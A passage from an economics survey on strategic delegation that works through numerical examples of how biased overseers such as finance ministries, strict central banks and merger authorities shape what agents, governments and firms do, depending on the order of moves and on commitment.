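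Fershtman and Judd accept that in a market with no uncertainty, an owner might as well order her manager to produce 6 if skew can only imitate leadership. But their owners write the contract before demand and costs are known, and a skewed manager can adapt to them in a way a fixed order can't. Owners keep their managers closer to profit maximisation when costs are uncertain and don't move together across firms, because it is harder to pick a distortion that suits every outcome. The skew also shrinks to zero as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist has no use for it.

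### An agent who backs off

A ministry that acts alongside the department should be lenient, because the department answers restraint by pushing harder, which hurts the public. A firm's owner, by contrast, wants an aggressive manager, because the rival firm answers extra output by producing less, which helps the owner. The difference comes from the slope of the other side's reaction function.

In the ministry's case, let *b* be the change in the agent's push for each extra unit of restraint. One more unit of restraint then lowers *y* by 1 − *b*. The public would want restraint to continue until *r* = (1 − *b*)*y*, whereas an overseer acting alongside the agent stops at *g*·*r* = *y*. The two agree if

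*g* = 1/(1 − *b*).

For the department, *b* is ½ and the best *g* is 2. If the agent ignored restraint, *b* would be 0 and the public should appoint an ally. If the agent backed off when restrained, *b* would be negative and the best overseer would be strict.

A factory that emits *p* units of pollution might behave like this. An environmental agency cleans up *r* of those units and charges the factory a fee per unit emitted that rises with *r*. If the factory earns 1 − *r* per unit after the fee and has other costs of *p*², its best choice is *p* = (1 − *r*)/2, so *b* is −½. The public's loss is still *y*² + *r*², which excludes the fee because it only transfers money from the factory to the agency.

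With no agency the public loses 0.25, as it did with the department. An unskewed agency acting alongside the factory cuts the loss to 0.080, and the best agency, with *g* = ⅔, cuts it to 0.077. The gain from the skew is small, but the direction of the best skew has reversed. The unskewed agency now cleans too little, because it overlooks the pollution that its cleaning deters. Full strictness is much less dangerous than it was with the department. The public loses 0.111 under it, less than half the loss with no agency.

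Fershtman and Judd found a similar reversal when firms compete on price. If one firm raises its price, its rival usually does best by raising its own, and both gain. Owners therefore want managers who are less aggressive than a profit-maximiser, so they penalise sales instead of rewarding them. Economists call actions *strategic complements* when more of one side's action makes the other side want to do more of its own, and *strategic substitutes* when it makes the other side want to do less. *Multimarket Oligopoly* uses this distinction to explain when aggressive behaviour in one market helps or hurts a firm against its rivals in another.

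The direction of the skew depends on both the slope of the reaction and whether the principal benefits from it. Prices and budget pushes are both strategic complements, but an owner gains when her rival raises its price, while the public loses when the department pushes harder. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, sort two-player games by both features. They put military spending by hostile countries in the group where each side's action hurts the other and also provokes more of it, and the department and ministry belong there too. In such games, a player who moves first does less than it would if both moved together, to avoid provoking the other. The ministry therefore cuts 0.2 when it leads, instead of the 0.333 it cuts when both move together.

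The direction of the skew may also depend less on the kind of competition if the principal has more ways to skew her appointee. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) finds that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether both managers compete on price, both compete on quantity, or one competes on each. With linear demand and constant costs, owners have enough control if they can pay each manager based on a combination of his own firm's profit and his rival's.

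### After the agent: strictness pays

If the ministry waits until the department has made its request, it cuts *r* = *p*/(1 + *g*), so a ministry with no skew cancels half of any push. The department can work out beforehand that an extra unit of push will raise its budget by only half a unit, for the same effort as before. In the other two orders, an extra unit raised the budget by a full unit, because the cut was already fixed or the department could not affect it.

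The department therefore minimises (*p*/2 − 1)² + *p*² and pushes by 0.4, less than it would with no ministry. The ministry then cuts this by 0.2. Acting last reduces the public's loss from 0.222 to 0.08 without any skew.

A stricter ministry reduces the public's loss further. A ministry with *g* = 0.5 cancels two-thirds of any push, so the department pushes by 0.3 and the public loses 0.05. A fully strict ministry cancels the whole push. The department then gets the same budget whatever it does, so it saves the effort of asking for extra. The ministry has nothing to cut, and the public loses nothing.

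The same ministry, with the same aims, left the public with a loss of 1 in the other two orders. When the ministry acts first or alongside, the department takes the size of the cut as given and tries to overcome it. When the ministry acts last, the department knows the cut will depend on how hard it pushes, and the ministry's bias changes that relationship. A principal can't get this effect by telling the ministry to act first, because that commits the ministry to a single cut, while its aims commit it to a response to every possible request.

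Vickers's *Delegation and the theory of the firm* opens with a case of this sort. A monopolist earns most if nobody enters its market, but if a newcomer does enter, accommodating it is more profitable than fighting it. The newcomer will enter only if it expects no fight. Managers who would fight even though it lowers profit can therefore earn their owners more than managers who maximise profit, provided the newcomer knows they would fight.

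Ludwick (1994), in *Reversing Roles*, compared the orders directly by having firm 1 produce first in Fershtman and Judd's two-firm model. Firm 1's owner chooses no skew, because a manager who leads and maximises profit already makes full use of the rival's reaction. The follower's owner chooses more skew than she would if the firms produced at the same time. With the numbers used above, her manager behaves as if each unit cost 4 less, compared with 2.4 less for each manager when both firms produce at once. The leader expects the follower to produce a lot whatever the leader does, so it produces only 4 and earns 8, while the follower produces 6 and earns 12. Without skewed managers, the leader would have earned 18 and the follower 9.

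The pattern also holds with more firms. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, model any number of firms producing one after another. The first firm never skews its manager's incentives, and each later firm skews them more than the one before it. With three firms and the same market, the reward for each extra unit of output would be 0 for the first manager, 1.33 for the second and 4 for the third. Profits also rise from the first firm to the last.

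*Distortionary Fiscal Policy and Monetary Policy Goals* (Adam and Billi, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion using a full model of an economy. In that model, a central bank that cares only about inflation is the best choice if it acts after the government, but does serious harm otherwise.

Full strictness gives a perfect result in the budget example partly because the department wants nothing except a bigger budget. The polluting factory, by contrast, makes money from emitting whether or not somebody cleans up afterwards. If the agency acts last and is fully strict, the factory still emits 0.25, the agency has to remove all of it, and the public loses 0.0625. The loss falls to 0.056 if the agency has no skew, and is smallest, at 0.05, if the agency has *g* = 0.5. An agency that acts last should therefore still be strict here, but it should leave some pollution that isn't worth the cost of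 removing.

### Who decides the order

If the ministry and the department can choose when to act, the principal may not get the order it wants. With an unskewed ministry, their own losses are:

| | Ministry acts first | Alongside | Ministry acts last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's loss | 0.20 | 0.222 | 0.08 |
| Department's loss | 0.72 | 0.889 | 0.80 |

The overseer and the agent would each most like the other to go first, and both do worst if they decide at the same time. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi studied games in which both players announce beforehand whether they will act early or late. They found that in a case like this one, the players will act one after the other, but either order is an equilibrium. The public loses 0.20 under one order and 0.08 under the other, so it has good reason to write the order into the budget procedure.

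It can't leave the choice of order to a strict ministry either. A fully strict ministry cares only about preventing overspending, which it achieves in every order, so it has no reason to prefer the order in which the public loses nothing to the two in which the public loses 1. Ludwick found a sharper conflict in competition between firms. The owner of the leading firm would earn more if her manager waited and produced at the same time as his rival, but no mix of profit and sales in his pay will persuade him to wait, so she would have to penalise him for producing early.

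Having the overseer act last also does little good if she doesn't look at what the agent has done. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mention a finding by Vardy that a leader gains nothing from moving first if the follower has to pay anything to observe the move. A ministry that signs off requests in December but bases its cuts on what departments usually ask for is in effect acting alongside them. If it is also strict, departments will pad their requests to allow for the cut, and the public may be worse off than with no ministry.

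### When the agent knows something useful

So far, the public has wanted the same budget every year, so it lost nothing when the department stopped asking. Real departments often know things that should affect their budgets, such as how bad the harvest was. Suppose the right budget is θ above the usual level, where θ averages zero and has variance σ², and only the department knows θ. The public loses (*y* − θ)² + *r*², and the department, which still wants one unit too much, loses (*y* − θ − 1)² + *p*². The ministry has the same aims as before, so it tries to hold the budget at its usual level and doesn't try to guess θ from the request.

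If a fully strict ministry acts last, it cancels every request, including the justified ones. The department asks for nothing, the budget never changes, and the public loses θ² each year, or σ² on average.

With no ministry, the department pushes by (1 + θ)/2. Its budget misses the right level by (1 − θ)/2, and the average squared miss is (1 + σ²)/4. Full strictness is therefore better than no ministry only if σ² < (1 + σ²)/4, or σ² < ⅓. Since the department's bias is 1, full strictness can deter perfectly and still be worse than no ministry, even when the right budget varies by less than the bias.

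| Public's average loss | σ² = 0 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = ⅓ | σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ministry | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| Acts last, fully strict | 0 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Acts last, no skew | 0.08 | 0.148 | 0.307 | 0.76 |
| Acts last, lenient (*g* = 2) | 0.118 | 0.169 | 0.286 | 0.621 |
| Acts first, no skew | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.283 | 0.45 |

Milder ministries do better than the fully strict one well before σ² reaches ⅓. A ministry with no skew does better than the fully strict one once σ² is above 0.25, because it leaves the department some reason to ask for more in a bad year. Rogoff's banker should not be fully strict for a related reason, although in that case the banker has the useful information, which is about the shock.

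A ministry that acts first makes the same cut of 0.2 every year. This reduces the department's excess without weakening its response to θ, much as Walsh's fixed charge lowered average inflation without changing how the banker responded to shocks. The public's loss is 0.20 + σ²/4, always 0.05 less than with no ministry. At σ² = 0.1, this loss is more than double the loss under a fully strict ministry that acts last. At σ² = 1, it is less than half, and an ally who sets her cut in advance does better than any ministry, strict or lenient, that waits to see the request and pulls it back towards the usual level.

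## What happens when a strict central bank faces a government that overspends?

A central bank has a harder job than the finance ministry in the budget example, which only had to restrain a department. The bank's decisions affect both what the government spends and what inflation everyone else expects. Rogoff's model left out the government, which Adam and Billi later added.

In their model, households work, buy goods from firms and value public goods. Firms have enough market power to charge 20% more than their costs, so people work and consume less than would be best. Changing prices uses up resources in proportion to the square of the change. The government chooses its spending on public goods and, because it can't borrow, pays for them in the same period with a tax on wages. The central bank sets the interest rate. Society is the principal, the government is the agent, and the central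 bank is the overseer.

This government wants exactly what society wants, so it has no bias in the sense used so far. It overspends because it can't commit.

### Why a well-meaning government overspends

Households decide how much to consume now based on the interest rate and how much they expect to consume later. A government that takes both as given concludes that its spending won't affect private consumption. It expects any extra public goods to come entirely from extra work, so it spends until the last unit is worth only the effort needed to produce it.

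But next year's government will reason the same way. The taxes it needs will discourage work and leave households with less to consume, and households that foresee this cut back today. A government that could commit would take this into account and spend less. Without commitment, higher spending leads to higher taxes, which lower output and make it more tempting to boost output by spending even more.

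The central bank is tempted to inflate, as in Barro and Gordon's model, so inflation ends up too high as well.

Adam and Billi set the model's parameters so that, with full commitment, public goods would take 20% of output and the tax rate would be 24%. Without commitment, the loss equals giving up 8.26% of private consumption every quarter. Public spending is about 14% higher than it should be, which raises it from 20% to between 21% and 22% of output. Inflation is 4.5% per quarter, or about 19% a year.

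About four-fifths of the loss is the cost of changing prices, which at this rate of inflation uses up around 8% of output. The rest, equivalent to 1.6% of consumption, comes from a poor balance between work, private goods and public goods. The total loss therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost of changing prices, and is only 0.13% if prices are almost free to change.

### Why full strictness can backfire

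Adam and Billi then make the bank stricter by giving it the objective

(1 − α)*u* − α(Π − 1)²/2

where *u* is households' welfare in the current quarter and Π − 1 is inflation. At α = 0, the bank shares society's aims. At α = 1, it cares only about inflation.

| Arrangement | Inflation per quarter | Public spending, compared with commitment | Loss, as a share of private consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
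| Both can commit | 0 | the same | 0 |
| No strictness, any order | 4.5% | 14% higher | 8.3% |
| Best strictness, bank first or alongside | 2.1% | 45% higher | 4.8% |
| Full strictness, bank first or alongside | 0 | over 70% higher | 8.0% |
| Full strictness, government first | 0 | the same | 0 |

Suppose the government moves first and the bank is fully strict. If the government buys more public goods, firms need more workers, and wages and prices start to rise. The bank then raises interest rates enough to stop any inflation, which leads households to consume less. The government anticipates that each extra unit of public goods will reduce private consumption by about one unit. This is the economy's actual trade-off, so the government spends what it would have spent under commitment.

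If the bank moves first or at the same time, the government takes the interest rate as given and goes back to assuming that private consumption is fixed. It then limits its spending only because more spending raises inflation, which uses up resources. This loss rises with the square of inflation, so a small increase does real harm when inflation is already 4.5% a quarter but almost none when it is zero. By bringing inflation down, a strict bank therefore weakens the government's reason to limit spending. When the bank is fully strict, Adam and Billi's equations imply that public spending reaches about 36% of output and the tax rate about 43%.

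The best value of α is 0.995 if the bank and the government move at the same time and 0.997 if the bank moves first. The penalty is on squared inflation, and 2% squared is only 0.0004, so α has to be close to 1 before the penalty has much effect. At the best outcome, a bank with α = 0.995 minds inflation roughly two and a half times as much as households do. Unlike a bank with α = 1, it still cares about their welfare.

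With the main set of numbers, full strictness is slightly better than none when the bank doesn't move last, with a loss of 7.96% instead of 8.26%. But full strictness was worse than none in seven of the ten sets of assumptions Adam and Billi tried. When prices are almost free to change, full strictness raises the loss from 0.13% to 7.96%.

### Why some strictness helps in every order

In the small timing model, an overseer who moved first needed no bias, and one who moved alongside the agent needed to be lenient. Adam and Billi's bank should be strict in all three orders of moves because it has a commitment problem of its own. Firms always set prices based on what they expect the bank to do later, so strictness offsets the pull towards inflation, as it did for Rogoff's banker.

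If the bank doesn't move last, its strictness has to serve two conflicting purposes. Lower inflation saves resources but gives the government less reason to restrain its spending. The best compromise removes a little over half of the inflation and leaves the rest to deter spending.

That compromise amounts to inflation of nearly 9% a year, far above what any major central bank aims for. It is hard to take as advice. The model has no government debt, and only inflation discourages the government from overspending, so inflation has to be high to restrain it.

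The result also depends on the kind of tax, because overspending matters much less when the taxes that pay for it don't discourage work. In *Monetary Conservatism and Fiscal Policy*, Adam and Billi (2007) had earlier studied a similar economy with lump-sum taxes, where every household pays the same amount however much it earns. Without commitment, the loss was about 1% of consumption, and the best inflation rate cut it to 0.07%. That rate was only about 0.1% a quarter, even though public spending was then 7.5% too high.

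A fully strict bank was therefore close to the best choice when the bank and the government moved at the same time, and it again restored the commitment outcome when the government moved first. Full strictness is dangerous only if the government ignores the bank's response and its taxes make overspending costly.

### Who moves first in practice

In their earlier paper, Adam and Billi thought the government probably moves first, because passing a budget takes longer than setting interest rates. They added that the order isn't obvious, because interest rates take a long time to affect the economy. As with the finance ministry, the order in which the two act matters less than whether the government takes the bank's response into account.

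Libich, Hughes Hallett and Stehlík (2007), in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy Interaction With Various Degrees and Types of Commitment*, ask how long each side must stick to its choice instead of who goes first. The bank chooses low or high inflation, and the government chooses a balanced budget or a deficit. Their government is biased, in that it wants output above its normal level. In the case they focus on, the bank prefers one equilibrium, low inflation with a balanced budget, and the government prefers another, high inflation with a deficit.

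An invented example shows how the length of a commitment can determine which equilibrium results. Each year, the bank and the government each get 2 in their own preferred equilibrium and 1 in the other's. Both get 0 if low inflation coincides with a deficit or high inflation with a balanced budget. The government can revise its budget every year, but the bank's choice is fixed for three years.

If the bank chooses low inflation and the government starts with a deficit, both get 0 in the first year. The government then faces two more years of low inflation, so it balances the budget. The bank gets 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 over the three years, compared with 3 if it accepts high inflation from the start. The bank will therefore choose low inflation whatever it expects the government to do, and a government that knows this will balance its budget immediately. If the bank's choice were fixed for only two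 years, it would get 2 either way, so it would no longer be certain to choose low inflation.

In the full model, Libich and colleagues found that the bank's commitment must outlast the government's, and that how much longer it must last depends on how patient the two sides are and how the economy works. If the bank is very impatient, no length of commitment is enough. The researchers recommend writing a numerical inflation target into law, because a law is hard to revise.

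Holding firm first works for the central bank in Libich and colleagues' game but can be disastrous for the one in Adam and Billi's model. The government's best reply to low inflation in the game is to balance its budget, while in the model low inflation makes the government spend more. As with the department and the polluting factory, the right overseer depends on how the agent responds to restraint.

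### Lambertini's case against conflicting aims

Lambertini is much less optimistic in *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions with a Conservative Central Bank* (2005). She found that a strict bank and a government that shares society's aims can work against each other until output is higher, and inflation lower, than either of them wants. Public spending in her model has almost no value in itself. It raises output but leaves households with less to consume.

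A small version of her model shows where the trouble comes from. Leave out the shocks and set every coefficient to 1. Output is then *y* = *g* + π − πe, where *g* is public spending above its normal level, and society loses

π² + (*y* − 1)² + 2*g*.

The government minimises this loss, which adds a penalty for spending to the loss from the earlier central-bank example. The bank ignores that penalty and may be biased.

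If the central bank and the government act together, the government thinks an extra unit of spending will raise inflation by 1 and output by 2, counting both the direct effect and the effect of surprise inflation. It therefore spends (1 − π)/2. As in Adam and Billi's model, lower inflation leads to higher spending.

| Bank | Order | Inflation | Spending above normal | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
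| Society's weight and target | Alongside | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Target of −1 | Alongside | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| One-third of society's weight on output | Alongside | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Minds only inflation | Alongside | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Target of −1 | Government first | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Minds only inflation | Government first | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With full commitment, the loss would be 1. Without it, a bank that shares society's weight and target produces a loss of 2.

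Svensson's remedy was to lower the bank's target to −1, which would bring inflation to zero if spending stayed at its normal level. But at zero inflation, the government wants to spend 0.5. That raises output, so the bank has less reason to inflate and tightens policy. Lower inflation then makes the government spend more, and this continues until inflation is −1 and spending is 1. Society's loss is then 3, which is higher than it would have been with no skew.

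A bank that puts less weight on output does much better. It doesn't aim for inflation below zero, so it gives the government less encouragement to spend. The best weight in this version is one-third of society's, which gives a loss of 1.2. Changing the target worked better than changing the weight in the earlier monetary model, but the ranking can reverse once the government reacts.

This largely explains why Lambertini disagrees with Adam and Billi. Adam and Billi change the weight. Lambertini's main case is a bank with a lower inflation target, and the other banks she simulated also had targets below zero.

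The two also agree about the order of moves. Lambertini simulated her full model with 4,000 random draws of its parameters and found that, without commitment, the best order was for the government to move first. In her main case, this gained about 0.6% of output compared with both moving at once. A government that moves first spends less because it knows the bank would tighten in response to a large expansion.

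### Promises, shared targets and separate tasks

Lambertini also found that letting the bank commit to a rule gains nothing if the government keeps its discretion. The government will respond to any rule as it sees fit, so the bank can only choose among the outcomes that this response allows, which it could already do by moving first.

In the small version, the bank with an inflation target of −1 meets both its targets, with inflation of −1 and output of 1. It therefore has nothing to gain from a promise, even though society is doing badly. This result depends on the bank not caring what public spending costs. Lambertini notes that a bank that did care would promise looser policy to give the government less reason to spend.

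If the government can bind itself and the bank's target is set correctly, society gets the full commitment outcome even though the bank keeps its discretion.

When neither the central bank nor the government can commit, Lambertini recommends one of two arrangements. The first gives both the same targets, with an inflation target below society's ideal and the cost of public spending included in both objectives. The second makes the bank responsible only for inflation and the government responsible for output and the cost of its spending. If the government moves first, the second arrangement is very close to Adam and Billi's fully strict bank, and it also reaches the commitment outcome.

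If the central bank and the government move at the same time, separate tasks are harder to arrange, because the government also needs a lower output target. In the small version, it would have to aim for 0.5 instead of 1. Shared targets are difficult for the same reason, since the government would have to adopt an inflation target below the one society wants. A legislature can write a target into a central bank's mandate, but it is much less clear who could set one for an elected government. A principal who could set the government's aims would also have less need for an overseer.

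Dixit and Lambertini reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Symbiosis of Monetary and Fiscal Policies in a Monetary Union* (2003). As Lambertini summarises it, if the central bank and the governments agree on the ideal levels of output and inflation, they can reach both in any order of moves, with or without commitment. They don't need to agree on which matters more, because the best fiscal policy in this model closes any gap in output and leaves no trade-off between the two.

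In Adam and Billi's model, a central bank with no skew agrees with the government about everything, and the order of moves makes no difference. Agreement removes the conflict between the two authorities, but society still loses 8.26% of consumption because neither can commit.

### When the averages are already right

The case for a strict bank weakens if the only remaining problem is responding to shocks. Blake and Kirsanova (2011), in *Inflation Conservatism and Monetary-Fiscal Policy Interactions*, assume that a production subsidy has already removed the temptation to push output above normal. They study how the bank and a government that shares society's aims handle an unexpected rise in firms' costs. Neither commits to future policy, and the government has debt to manage.

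A strict central bank raises interest rates more sharply to fight inflation. The government responds to the weaker economy by cutting spending less than it otherwise would, which partly offsets the bank's efforts. Inflation is steadier, but interest rates, government spending and consumption all swing more, and society usually ends up worse off.

When the government has no debt on average, a very slightly strict central bank brings a tiny gain, but only if the government moves first or the two move together. With debt of 30% of annual output, Blake and Kirsanova found no gain at any degree of strictness. At that level of debt, higher interest rates make the debt grow noticeably faster, so even a bank that shares society's aims first cuts rates to reduce the debt, then raises them a quarter later. Letting the government adjust taxes, alone or together with spending, doesn't change the general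 conclusion.

The loss from lacking commitment is also smaller here than in Adam and Billi's model. When the government adjusts only its spending, the loss is about 0.5% of consumption compared with full commitment if the bank and government share society's aims, but a strict bank can quickly double it.

Similarly, in Rogoff's model, the central banker's bias is purely harmful once the temptation to inflate is gone. Blake and Kirsanova describe their work as a complement to Adam and Billi's, which mostly concerns long-run averages. The value of a strict bank therefore depends on whether those averages are wrong to begin with.

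### When the government can borrow

A government that can borrow can delay paying for its spending, so a strict central bank affects it in two opposite ways. *Central Bank Credibility and Fiscal Responsibility* (Schreger, Yared and Zaratiegui, 2024) studies both in a two-period model where taxes bring in less than the government would ideally spend. The government borrows in the first period, the bank then decides how far to support the extra spending with easier policy, and in the second period the bank can use inflation to reduce the real value of the debt.

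A stricter central bank keeps real interest rates higher, which gives the government less reason to borrow. But the bank is less likely to inflate the debt away, so lenders will lend more. To see how these effects combine, suppose taxes bring in 1 in each period and the government values spending in each period by its logarithm, so it dislikes spending a lot in one period and little in the next.

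| Bank | Received now for each unit owed later | Amount the government would like to owe | Most that lenders expect it to repay | Amount it owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fairly strict | 1.20 | 0.083 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Stricter | 1.10 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Minds only inflation | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Moving from the lenient bank to the fairly strict one raises borrowing, because the lenders' distrust had limited how much the government could borrow. Beyond that point, more strictness lowers borrowing, because lenders are willing to lend more than the government wants to borrow.

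Schreger and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where borrowing falls to nothing at both extremes of strictness. Nobody lends to a government whose bank will inflate away the debt, and a government gains nothing by borrowing when its bank won't support the spending at all. If the debt were indexed to prices, the bank couldn't inflate it away, and a stricter bank would always reduce borrowing. The direction of the effect near each extreme stays the same if the bank moves before the government, but there can be more than one equilibrium if they move at the same time.

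They use the model to interpret two episodes. Greek inflation averaged more than 10% over the two decades before the euro's launch in 1999. Joining the euro gave Greece a much stricter central bank, interest rates fell to historic lows, and the government built up large debts. In August 2020, the Federal Reserve said it would let inflation run above 2% for a time, and Congress then passed two very large spending bills. In their reading, lenders' distrust had been limiting Greek borrowing, so a stricter central bank led the government to borrow more. Distrust was not limiting borrowing in the United States, where they think a more lenient central bank increased it.

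Both stories fit the theory, but neither is strong evidence for it. Congress was also responding to a pandemic, and joining a currency union changed much more for Greece than the strictness of its central bank. Schreger and colleagues themselves call for systematic empirical work.

Extra borrowing isn't necessarily bad in their model, because the government shares society's aims and starts with too little money. But it is a problem if society wants less debt. A government that lenders distrust has the most to gain from a stricter bank, so it is the most likely to support one, and it will then use the lenders' new confidence to borrow more. The extra debt also gives the bank more reason to inflate, which offsets some of the strictness. Schreger and colleagues therefore suggest that such a country adopt credible limits on government borrowing when it makes its central bank stricter.

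## Can a biased overseer change what the agent proposes, learns or reveals?

In the cases so far, the overseer's bias changes how much the agent does, such as how hard it pushes for a budget or how much it spends or borrows. The bias can also change which options the agent proposes and what the overseer learns about them, because overseers often depend on the agent for both. For example, a firm chooses which merger to put before a competition authority, and an agency decides how carefully to study a chemical before it proposes a ban.

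### Which merger does the firm submit?

In merger control, society is the principal, the firm is the agent and the competition authority is the overseer. An authority with a total welfare standard approves any merger that benefits firms and consumers taken together. One with a consumer standard ignores profits and blocks any merger that harms consumers. Katsoulacos, Metsiou and Ulph (2016), in *Optimal Substantive Standards for Competition Authorities*, report that the European Union and the United States use a consumer standard, while Canada and Australia seem to be moving towards total welfare.

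Many economists think society should care about the total surplus of consumers and firms, so the consumer standard looks like a mistake. But suppose a firm can carry out only one of two mergers.

| | Profit | Effect on consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger A | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Merger B | 6 | 3 | 9 |

An authority that weighs total welfare would approve either A or B, so the firm submits A and society gains 6. An authority that applies a consumer standard would reject A, so the firm submits B and society gains 9. The authority acts last, so its strictness affects what the firm submits, as the finance ministry's did.

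Under the strict consumer standard, society forgoes a gain of 6 if A is the only merger available. If A is always possible and B is possible with probability *p*, society gains 9*p* on average under the consumer standard and 6 under the other. The consumer standard is therefore better for society on average when *p* is above two-thirds.

An authority that shared society's aims couldn't credibly threaten to block A, just as the official who shared them couldn't credibly refuse to build the levee on the flood plain. This assumes that the firm can submit only once. If it could submit B after a refusal, an authority with society's aims would also refuse A whenever *p* was above two-thirds, and there would be no need to bias it.

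*Merger Policy with Merger Choice* (Nocke and Whinston, 2011) credits *Could Politicians Be More Right Than Economists* (Lyons, 2003) with first identifying the problem that arises when firms choose which merger to propose. *A Consumer Surplus Defense in Merger Control* (Fridolfsson, 2007) also found that a bias towards consumers can raise welfare, even though it blocks some good mergers where the alternative is no merger.

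The argument fails if mergers save only fixed costs, such as the cost of a second head office. These savings don't lower prices, so any merger between competitors can only hurt consumers. A consumer standard then blocks every such merger, including those that would raise total welfare, and the firm has no better merger to propose instead.

### How strict should the standard be?

Neither standard is usually the best possible rule. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, look for the best rule when the authority can check the proposed merger but can't see the firm's alternatives. They find that the authority should set a minimum effect on consumers that depends on the merger's profitability. If the firm sometimes has more than one merger to choose from, the authority should block some mergers that would raise total welfare, and should never approve one that would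 lower it.

The reasoning resembles Rogoff's case for a slightly strict central banker. Society loses almost nothing when the authority blocks a merger that barely raises welfare, and the firm may then propose another merger, which will usually raise welfare by more. The authority should be strictest about the most profitable mergers, because these are the most likely to displace another merger. A merger that earns the firm nothing displaces no other merger, so the authority has no reason to be strict about it.

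To see how strict the rule can get, suppose that profits range from 0 to 1 and effects on consumers from −1 to 1, with every combination equally likely. The number of mergers open to the firm varies randomly around an average of μ (a Poisson distribution). Let *r* be the smallest effect on consumers that the authority will accept from a merger with profit *u*. At the best *r*, the authority is indifferent between this merger and whatever the firm would do if refused. Armstrong and Vickers's condition then becomes

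d*r*/d*u* = μ(1 − *r*)²/4 − 1, starting from *r* = 0 at *u* = 0.

| Average number of possible mergers | Minimum effect on consumers at a profit of 0.5 | Minimum effect on consumers at a profit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm never has a choice | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The consumer standard is exactly right when the firm has four possible mergers on average, too strict when it has fewer, and too lenient when it has many more. An authority would find it hard to use this rule directly because it would have to estimate how many mergers the firm had considered and rejected.

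Katsoulacos and colleagues extend the argument to other practices that can raise prices, such as bundling products or signing exclusive contracts. If a firm has only one such practice available, the total welfare standard is better. If none of the practices lowers costs, the two standards lead to the same decisions. The consumer standard does best when the practices greatly reduce unit costs and the firm already has a lot of market power. Such a firm already charges a high price, so a practice that lowers its costs is less likely to raise the price further. More of its options therefore pass the consumer standard, which reduces the risk of blocking them all. When some practices save much more than others, the total welfare standard is better.

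The right amount of strictness can also differ between mergers that affect consumers equally. Suppose three firms sell the same product and the price equals 10 minus their total output. Firms 0 and 1 have unit costs of 4, and firm 2 has unit costs of 2. They produce 1, 1 and 3 units, so the price is 5 and their profits are 1, 1 and 9. Firm 0 can merge with either of the others.

| Firm 0 merges with | Unit cost after the merger | Price | Joint profit before | Joint profit after |
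|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 (small) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Firm 2 (large) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 |

Neither merger affects consumers, but the larger one raises profit by 6 and the smaller one by 2. The firms would therefore choose the larger one even if the smaller one were somewhat better for consumers. Nocke and Whinston show that this holds generally when firms compete on quantity. They conclude that the authority should require a bigger gain for consumers from a bigger merger, and should accept a merger that neither helps nor harms consumers only if it involves the smallest partner.

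Nocke and Whinston's authority cares only about consumers, who would welcome any merger that lowered prices. To follow the rule, it must either commit in advance or be stricter than the consumers it serves. They get the same main result when the authority cares about total welfare. But in earlier work they found conditions under which an authority can judge each merger on its own merits, one of which was that no firm belongs to more than one possible merger. Firms then don't have to give up one merger to make another, so blocking the first doesn't lead them to propose the second.

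### When the firm has to look for options

Suppose the firm's options are no longer free, and it must spend 5 to search for a merger. A search always finds A, and finds B with probability 0.8. If the options were free, the consumer standard would be better than the total welfare standard, because 0.8 is more than two-thirds. But under the consumer standard the firm expects a profit of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which doesn't cover the cost of the search, so it never searches. Under the total welfare standard it searches, finds A and submits it, and society gains 1 after the cost of the search instead of nothing.

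It can even make sense to approve bad mergers. Suppose a firm can spend 4 to search for a merger, and is equally likely to find either of two. One brings a profit of 2 and benefits consumers by 10. The other brings a profit of 10 and costs consumers 11, so it lowers total welfare by 1. If the authority approves only the good one, the firm expects a profit of 1 before the search cost, so it doesn't search. If the authority approves both, the firm expects 6 and searches. Total welfare then rises by 5.5 on average, or 1.5 after subtracting the search cost.

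Armstrong and Vickers find that when the agent has to search for projects, the best rule may approve some harmful ones. The principal then does better with an overseer who cares more about the agent's payoff than the principal does. How strict a merger authority should be therefore depends partly on how much effort firms must put into finding merger partners.

### Making an agency earn approval

Turner (2021), in *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias*, studies an agency that can improve the quality of a policy by investing in its own capacity, while an overseer reviews its actions. He finds that if oversight strengthens the agency's incentive to invest, the principal gains when the agency and the overseer are biased in opposite directions. Quality can then be higher than if the principal monitored the agency herself.

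An invented example shows one way this can happen. The public's favourite rule is at 0 on a line. The agency will write only the rule it prefers, but it can improve the rule's quality, and each unit of quality takes one unit of effort. A reviewer then upholds the rule or strikes it down. If she strikes it down, everyone gets 0. If she upholds it, the agency gets 3 minus its effort, and the public and the reviewer each get the rule's quality minus the squared distance between the rule and their own favourite.

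| Agency's rule | Reviewer's favourite | Quality needed for approval | Public's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (ally) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 3.06 | 0 |

If the reviewer shares the public's aims, the agency does just enough to make the rule no worse than having no rule. A reviewer at −0.5 dislikes the rule more, so the agency must make it much better to get it past her, and the public benefits from the extra quality. In Jo's model, a biased agency head made the civil servant draft a more moderate policy, whereas here the agency keeps the policy where it is and raises its quality.

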